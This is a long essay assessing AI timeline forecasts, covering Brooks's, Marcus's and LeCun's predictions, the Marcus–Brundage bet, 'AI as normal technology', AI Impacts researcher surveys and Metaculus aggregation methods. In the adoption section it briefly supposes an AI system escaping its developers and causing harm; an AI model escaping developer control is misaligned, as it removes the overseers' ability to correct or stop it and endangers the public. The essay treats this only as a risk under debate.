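In a review of his own predictions, Brooks asks whether he saw language models coming and answers "No and yes". He had correctly predicted that the next big thing would win general acceptance no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key paper. The paper that introduced the Transformer appeared in June 2017. But he did not know that the big thing would be language models, and he had wrongly expected something beyond deep learning. Language models, he explains, are very large deep networks.

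None of Brooks's 2018 predictions were about programming or mathematics, where AI has since moved fastest, so his score doesn't show whether he would have been wrong about those fields.

Brooks's predictions about robotics have held up well. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, or carry a package from a van into a house. He reports that nobody has yet shown a robot that reliably does even one of the elderly-care tasks, and he now thinks both kinds of robot are much further off than 2028.

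Brooks's record on driverless cars is more mixed. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's taxi company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he is almost certainly right. But he also predicted that no such service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. People in several cities already hail a Waymo much as they would an Uber, so that prediction looks wrong by at least six years.

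Brooks says he was right in cases like this because companies delivered less than they promised. Waymo's cars rely on customer agents, remote staff who can give the car commands, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many cars sent remote staff confirmation requests at once that stationary Waymos blocked intersections. Brooks has a point about autonomy, but the 2018 prediction was about a service that passengers could use. A forecaster who decides afterward what counts as fulfilling a prediction will nearly always seem accurate.

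Brooks comes closest to giving a date for AGI in his two predictions about a doglike robot and a childlike one, neither of which he has revised since 2018. Because both are about robots, Kokotajlo's forecast of AI that outperforms top experts at cognitive tasks could come true in 2027 without contradicting them, at least until such AI began to design robots.

Brooks also argues that people misjudge AI timelines in general because they assume that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at the same speed. He applies this to a chief executive's prediction that humanoid robots will be in 10% of US homes by 2030, replying that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

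Brooks's predictions about language models for the decade to 2036 focus on control. He expects the useful ones to show which data led to which output, and to run inside a lot of extra machinery that keeps them from making things up. In January 2026 he cited coding assistants as proof that this works, and called them real progress in a "narrow" field. "Narrow" now looks like the wrong word, because the field includes the work of building AI, and by November METR was attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

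### Marcus and his bets

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has bet against other people's dates more often than he has given his own. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus disputed the forecast and offered a wager in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Soon afterward Marcus said things might change in "fifty or even twenty years", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*. That would mean 2042 to 2072, though he offered the figures as possibilities, not a forecast.

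Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out the terms. Marcus had proposed a stake of $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of question
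- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

Musk did not reply. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus offered him another bet, of $1 million. An investor then raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not accept that offer either, and Marcus would have won the bet.

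The tasks in the 2022 bet, which Musk ignored, are easier than the term "AGI" suggests. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If they are right, Musk would probably have won.

### The ten Brundage tasks

At the end of 2024 Marcus found someone to bet with. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI and who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, agreed to ten tasks that AI should be able to do by the end of 2027. He wins if AI can do eight. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, group the tasks by the people who could do them:

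- Ordinary adults can follow a new film, follow a new novel, write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts, and learn a new video game within hours.
- Experts can write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases, and write 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Only the most able people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, make a Nobel-caliber discovery, or put arbitrary published proofs into checkable form.

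If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone taking Brundage's side purely for the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. But both men promised to donate their own stake whatever happened, so the result only decides who picks the charities. A panel of judges will rule on what AI could have done at a reasonable cost, so a task can count even if no company tried it.

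In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. Other counts are higher. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of the year's forecasts, said AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025, though it agreed with Marcus that AI could do fewer than four of the tasks. In 2026 AI became good at turning long published proofs into checkable form, so that task is probably within reach too. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof can be a "Nobel-caliber scientific discovery", since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

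Zero is therefore too low, but even a generous count falls well short of eight. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, and it may fail both the book and the screenplay. In August, a Planned Obsolescence post discussed a less demanding literary test: writing an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired example of the genre. Cotra consulted two AI models, and both answered that AI clearly could not do it yet. If AI fails the book and the screenplay, Brundage needs it to complete every remaining task, including those that allow no bugs or invented facts. An early Metaculus forecast put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, and he still looks like the favorite.

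A win for Marcus would be weaker evidence about AGI than the bet's framing suggests. Both men agreed that AI completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general ability, but it doesn't follow that completing only seven would be evidence against it. One reader commented that the book, the screenplay and the discovery require much more than AGI, because hardly any people could manage them. Brundage could lose the bet even if AI could do most office work in 2027.

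### "Pure fantasy"

Marcus's clearest error is about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", Todd reports. That same month AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but it also explains that someone could reasonably have doubted Schmidt because Olympiad problems have known answers, and success on them might not have carried over to open questions.

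The forecast that Marcus dismissed came true in about 15 months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, perhaps the best-known problem in discrete geometry (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In July one of Anthropic's models settled a question that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

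Many others were in the same position, including nearly all the AI researchers who answered surveys. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the Olympiad result immensely impressive, in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced, but he listed obstacles between contest problems and research, such as the need to plan over months and the lack of training data. He had already bet that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. He conceded in 2026, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* describes how he changed his mind.

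Marcus (2026) responded to the results in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its model's design, training or failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a real step toward AGI, or only a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data in a field where a machine can check every answer. This is a fair question, and outsiders need the failure rate to answer it. His position is also much weaker than "pure fantasy", because he accepts the mathematical results and disputes only whether the ability will spread to other fields.

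### Marcus on the method

Marcus has made the case in op-eds for general readers that AI companies are using the wrong method. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued in February that companies had spent about half a trillion dollars on the idea that more data and computation would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, published in *The New York Times* that September, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus (2025) took the disappointment with that model as a sign that others were starting to agree with him.

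Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their medians later during the summer of 2025, but unlike Marcus, they moved them earlier again when the measurements changed in 2026. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027 and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. When a comment in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived, he and two colleagues replied that this confused high test scores with flexibility in the real world (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*).

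A market on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* page lists his longer-range predictions for 2029, including that pure language models will still make things up and that human experts will still far outperform AI in many jobs. So he has a timeline of sorts, with AGI some time after 2029.

His one-year record is good partly because he predicts failures that are easy to find. As he predicted, language models still invented facts in 2025 and no company announced AGI. Neither outcome shows how much the models improved, which is what the people who set dates were trying to forecast.

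### LeCun's argument and his dates

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, accepts that machines will one day be smarter than people but thinks language models are the wrong way to get there. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that an intelligent system needs a *world model*, which predicts how the world will change and how the system's own actions would affect it. The system can then test plans before acting. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and LeCun doubts that text contains enough information about the physical world.

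He has supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. The obvious objection is that bytes are a poor unit, since most of what a child sees in one second closely resembles what the child saw the second before, while writers have already compressed the information in text.

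His other argument was easier to test. He argued that because a language model writes one word after another, if each word has some small chance of taking the answer off course for good, a long answer will almost certainly fail. With a 1% chance per word, an answer of 100 words stays on course 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one of 1,000 words almost never does. The argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models turned out to correct many of their own errors, so compounding errors did not limit language models as he had argued. By early 2026 METR was measuring models on tasks that take a skilled person half a day.

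LeCun's dates came down while his argument stayed the same:

| When | What he said | Arrival dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AI with something like human common sense is decades away | 2040s or later |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take at least a decade, probably much more | 2034 or later |
| October 2024 | Several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer | About 2030 to 2034, or later |
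| January 2025 | Something better will replace today's language models within three to five years | 2028 to 2030, for the new method only |

In October 2024 LeCun pointed out that the "few thousand days" forecast by Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to between six and nine years, so the two did not disagree much. He added that things in AI almost always take longer. Although LeCun was the field's leading skeptic, his estimate overlapped with Altman's and was about the same as Hinton's.

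LeCun's forecast depends on how fast researchers develop world models, so progress in language models gives him little reason to change it. He can also shorten his timeline without conceding anything to people who expect AGI from larger language models. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and started a company to build AI around world models. People will be able to judge his claim about world models by what the company makes, but his claim that language models will not lead to AGI depends on what his competitors make.

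### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI resembles electricity or the internet. It could change the world a great deal, but over decades, and people would stay in control of it. Their argument separates steps that talk of "AGI by 2030" runs together:

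1. Researchers invent a method, such as a better way to train models.
2. Companies turn the method into applications that work reliably for a particular job.
3. People adopt the applications, and organizations slowly change their rules, training and workflows to get the benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods can improve very fast, while adoption moves only as fast as institutions change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people there have good reason to demand proof first. They also noted that about 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it helped with only 0.5%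 to 3.5% of working hours.

In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there is no level of ability at which large economic effects suddenly begin. If they are right, an arrival date for AGI is not much use to anyone planning for its effects. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a weaker version of their argument in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, writing that scientists run experiments and direct teams as well as reason, so AI may not transform science until after it has automated many jobs that are more routine.

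In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint piece for the magazine *Asterisk* with their best-known opponents, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until something like full AGI existed, and that full AGI would *not* be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The second point undercuts the claim that asking when AGI will arrive is the wrong question. If AI stops being a normal technology once AGI exists, the arrival date matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on AGI arriving later.

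Narayanan and Kapoor's position moved further in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks where a machine can check the answer and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They still think that human and organizational change, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast the effects arrive. They now want governments to reform institutions to prepare, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks.

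### Adoption so far

The data on AI adoption and its effects are mixed. Use has grown faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most of them thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $65 billion in September, while *AI 2027* projected $38 billion for its leading company at that point. But OpenAI's revenue has since come in about $20 billion below the company's earlier projections, according to a report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

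The effects are much harder to find. Todd sees no large change yet in GDP or employment. In September Marcus pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's low estimates of total-factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, one study found that coding agents led to more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it all. Narayanan and Kapoor described almost exactly this mechanism, in which a tool speeds up one step and work piles up at the next.

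The lack of large economic effects in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but less than it seems to, because people with much shorter timelines also predicted it. In early 2025, Todd argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. The evidence so far fits both the view that large effects will take decades and the view that they will arrive soon after AGI does.

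The two views differ most over AI research. An AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to change. It can check much of its work by machine, it has no regulator to satisfy, and its staff are eager to use the tools. If slow adoption is the bottleneck elsewhere, it should matter least in AI research, and METR's November assessment suggests that it does. Faster AI research would then produce more capable systems long before the rest of the economy had absorbed the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people outside the laboratory still have to adopt its advances before they cure a disease or raise wages. That reply is stronger on economic benefits than on the danger safety advocates have in mind, because a system that escapes its developers could do harm without anyone adopting it.

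### Which claims the last two years count against

Predictions that AI would arrive somewhat later than others claimed have held up well, but predictions of much longer timelines have not. Marcus was right that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he may turn out to be right about 2027 too. LeCun's 2023 prediction of "decades" looks much less likely to be right now that forecasters are debating whether AI will take over AI research next year or a few years later. Brooks's dates for robots have held up because progress in mathematics and programming has little to do with physical tasks such as carrying a package up steps.

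The wrong-method claim has a broad version and a narrow one. The broad version is that language models cannot reason, plan or find anything new, and that progress was running out. Hundreds of new theorems count heavily against it. The narrow version is that a model trained only to predict text will not reach AGI, however large it is. Nobody has tested this, because developers added training by trial and error, tools, memory, and software that checks proofs. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with older, rule-based programs, so he can count some of this as support. But if each success is credited to a different method, the claim gives little help to anyone trying to guess a date, who needs to know whether the companies will reach AGI by any method.

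The remaining part of the method claim is the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which Marcus raised in October and Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani raised a month later. Training by trial and error works best when answers can be checked automatically, and the quality of a novel or a business plan is much harder to check. The Brundage tasks happen to test this fairly well, since the literary ones are about as open-ended as a task can be. If AI passes those by the end of 2027, very little of the claim will remain.

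The claim that "When will AGI come?" is the wrong question has the best support so far on wages and productivity. Its weak point is the concession in *Asterisk* that full AGI would not be a normal technology. If so, people who want to know how long the present pace of change will last have to ask when AGI will come.

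## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an arrival date is worth arguing about, but most people in the dispute argue about one. Both sides, including Bostrom, Ord and Etzioni, have cited surveys of AI researchers to support their positions. A survey has an advantage over any single writer's record because hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question at the same time. But nearly every survey polls a new sample, so a shift between two surveys may come from different people answering as well as from people changing their minds.

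### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They used their looser definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most human professions, and told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
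|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The AGI attendees, the group that prompted Walsh's doubts about the sample, pulled the combined date down to 2040. The other three groups' dates were between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, and they noted that people who knew them were more willing to reply. If every group had replied at the same rate, the combined date would probably have been closer to 2050.

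The medians exclude the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% question. The average date was 2081, far later than the median, because respondents could choose years up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones.

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. In an earlier poll, at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, 41% of respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. That milestone is harder than HLMI, which explains some of the difference from later surveys, but probably not all of it.

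### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a larger survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, a much better defined population than Müller and Bostrom's. The team recruited from NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and from six publication venues in 2023. These surveys use the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task.

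| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median as 2059. The figure later changed to 2060, which Grace and colleagues attribute to small corrections in the code and data cleaning. Articles that give either year are therefore describing the same survey responses.

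The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger pool of venues doesn't seem to explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. The question format doesn't seem to explain it either, since even respondents given the format that yields later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

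The respondents' forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved, however. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, and the dates for those moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. It seems more likely that ChatGPT changed a general impression of how fast the field was going than that people worked out their HLMI date from the tasks machines still had to master, since the HLMI and task dates would then be expected to move together. The 10% date also barely changed. In 2023 it was still two years later than it had been in 2016, so the researchers had become much more confident about HLMI by mid-century without seeing a larger chance of it in the next few years.

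A 15% response rate could bias the results if people who expect AI soon are more likely to respond. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team could only compare traits it knew for everyone invited, and these did not include beliefs about AI.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey conducted in 2019, provides the only direct evidence of how the same researchers revised their timelines. It covers 296 researchers from the same two conferences, including some who had answered in 2016. The sample as a whole gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had answered before moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. That group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that their timelines lengthened, but it gives no sign that they shortened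 between 2016 and 2019.

### From three answers to one curve

No respondent ever saw the curve that produces a figure like 2047. Grace's team builds it in three steps:

1. Each person gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. The team finds the smooth curve, from a family called gamma distributions, that passes as close as possible to those points.
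3. For each future year, the team averages the height of everyone's curves. The median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts to see how much each analysis choice mattered. The gamma curve fit many individuals' answers poorly. It can match any two points exactly but not always three, and when it couldn't match all three, it tended to fit two closely and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, though, the combined result barely changed.

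The method of combining answers matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 2%, 10%, 30%, 95% and 98%. The average is 47%, so the averaged curve will reach 50% soon after 2047. The median is 30%, so a curve based on the median will reach 50% later. Adamczewski preferred the median, and he also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight.

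| 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, middle answer | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the labor question gives 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. The 2843 date comes from a minority of respondents who put almost no probability on full automation for centuries, which keeps the average probability below 80% until their estimates rise.

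The 2073 figure should not be treated as a correction of the 2047 figure, because Adamczewski had very low confidence that taking the middle answer is an improvement and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He has a strong case for showing how much the respondents disagree, which the headline figures hide. The middle half of their answers for the chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace's team asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

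### Two questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 gap between HLMI and full automation of labor also appeared in earlier samples, with the two dates 77 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022. The team assigns questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from one question reaching more cautious people.

The gap probably arises partly because respondents had to consider specific jobs before the labor question, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the job hardest to automate will naturally give a late date for automating all jobs. For this job, respondents most often named work in computing and mathematics, followed by science, so many researchers expected work like their own to be among the last automated.

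The bar for HLMI is also higher than its early date suggests. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that "every task" is very different from most tasks, that it includes physical work, and that machines must be both better and cheaper. On that reading, 2047 is the date for something more extreme than most public writers mean by AGI. Respondents who pictured something closer to AGI would have given an earlier date than the definition calls for, which would also widen the gap.

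One group of researchers put nearly the same event at 2047 in answer to one question and at 2116 in answer to another, so readers can't tell from the surveys which decade researchers expect it in. The surveys are more useful for measuring change, because the wording of each question has stayed almost the same over time. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast time remaining fell from 38 to 24 years for HLMI and from 142 to 93 years for full automation, a drop of a little over a third in both cases.

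Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely give its later date, the one for full automation of labor. Adamczewski checked 20 such articles and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### The mathematics forecast

Nobody can yet score a median of 2047, but the 2023 survey also asked when AI would be able to do particular things, and some of those dates have been overtaken. Respondents were to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it tried. They gave these 50% dates:

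- installing the electrical wiring in a new home: 2040
- proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal: 2045
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem: 2050

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. A strict judge might require a proof with no mathematician involved, but that would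 make the forecast only slightly more accurate, since it put the event 27 years away when it was three years away.

Respondents got the order of advances wrong as well as the pace. They expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a problem of this kind, but robots still can't wire a house. Underestimating the pace of all progress equally wouldn't explain this error. The researchers seem to have judged a task's difficulty for AI partly by how hard it is for people, including when they named computing and mathematics as the last jobs to be automated.

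### Answers that arrive late

Surveys also reach the public slowly for a field in which the median forecast can move 13 years in a single year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates its fieldwork to October 2023. The preprint came out quickly, in January 2024, but the journal version took until October 2025. The 2019 survey did not come out until 2022.

The 2024 survey took longer to publish than the earlier ones in the series. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for something more recent than the 2023 results, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts published them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that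 the forecast dates moved earlier again. But the researchers answered before AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and long before the proofs of 2026.

Because of these delays, people quote old opinions as current ones. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, more than two years after respondents had answered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the AI Impacts median as 2061, the figure from the 2016 survey, although the 2047 result had come out a year earlier. It also reports that 10% of respondents "answered 2026", which looks like a misreading of a 10% chance as 10% of respondents.

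Readers who want timeline forecasts collected in 2026 have to use panels that mix AI experts with superforecasters, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### Surveys that ask no date

Several recent surveys of AI researchers didn't ask about dates, though people often cite them as if they had. In 2025 an AAAI panel published the answers of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun and Marcus hold the same view. It doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, because a researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to have that idea by 2030. LeCun's own 2024 estimate began at about that year.

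A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the question gave no timeline. The AAAI and London results don't conflict, because respondents to the London survey could agree whether they expected AGI in five years or in five centuries.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have leaned toward an alarmist view. The London team instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that existential threat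 was not what worried researchers most. Both results can be right, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

Researchers' concern about AI does not closely follow their timelines. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median researcher in 2016 gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure was about the same in 2023, although the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved 14 years earlier. A survey in which researchers sound more worried therefore does not show that their timelines have shortened. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey, from November 2026, favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Some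 of them may expect superintelligence within a few years, while others may simply distrust the companies.

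## Forecasting platforms, tournaments and panels

The researcher surveys have changing samples and late results. Forecasting projects try to avoid these problems by asking the same people repeatedly, or by letting people change their forecasts at any time. They also recruit people with good forecasting records on other subjects. The projects' dates for AGI still differ by about two decades.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

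The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also helped found the Future of Life Institute, started Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone can sign up and forecast. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over future years. Metaculus merges these curves into a "community prediction", which leaves out bots by default and gives recent forecasts more weight. The date people quote is the median of the merged curve.

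Metaculus has used a formula that weights each forecast in proportion to e^√n, where n is 1 for the oldest forecast and rises by one for each newer one. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half of the weight, and the newest 190 carry about 90%. This keeps the forecast date current, but it also lets a few dozen people move it after striking news. People who update quickly after AI news are probably not typical forecasters, and 80,000 Hours suspects that people who forecast AI on Metaculus are unusually interested in it to begin with.

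The site does well on ordinary questions. Its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, though nobody can yet score forecasts of an AGI date this way. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### What would resolve the two AGI questions

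In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would be able to do four things. Three of them are to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT math section, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

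Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020, sets a higher bar. As copied in Manifold's question of the same title, the criteria require the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio. It must also assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a panel's ruling can resolve the question.

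The first question could easily resolve without anything most people would call AGI. 80,000 Hours' complaint that a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs applies even more to this question, since its tasks are all short. Ryan Carey warned in a comment under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) that the tasks were almost solved already and would not be enough to automate all human work. The model car task makes the second question harder to resolve without AGI, but that question doesn't test long projects or original research either.

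The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires someone to put one system through all of its tests, so AI can far exceed the tests without resolving it. In June 2026 forecasters still expected weakly general AI in June 2028, though after AI's Olympiad gold they were clearly not waiting for progress in high-school math. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to build a system that could both converse and play Atari games, and moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 when DeepMind released one, Gato, in 2022. The change was reasonable given how the question was written, but it was weak evidence of how close AGI was.

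The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In the latest Metaculus figures, the median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, and forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months later, around January 2030. Their median for general AI, the question with the model car, is November 2030, ten months after superintelligence. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, but the mismatch suggests that the general AI date is partly a forecast of progress in robotics.

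### The dates since 2020

The earlier values below come from The Decoder, 80,000 Hours, comments under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The October 2022 values come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The rest come from Metaculus.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
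|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet asked |
| August 2020 | 2032 | About 2070 at some point in 2020 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| April 2022 | About 2042, then about 2036 | |
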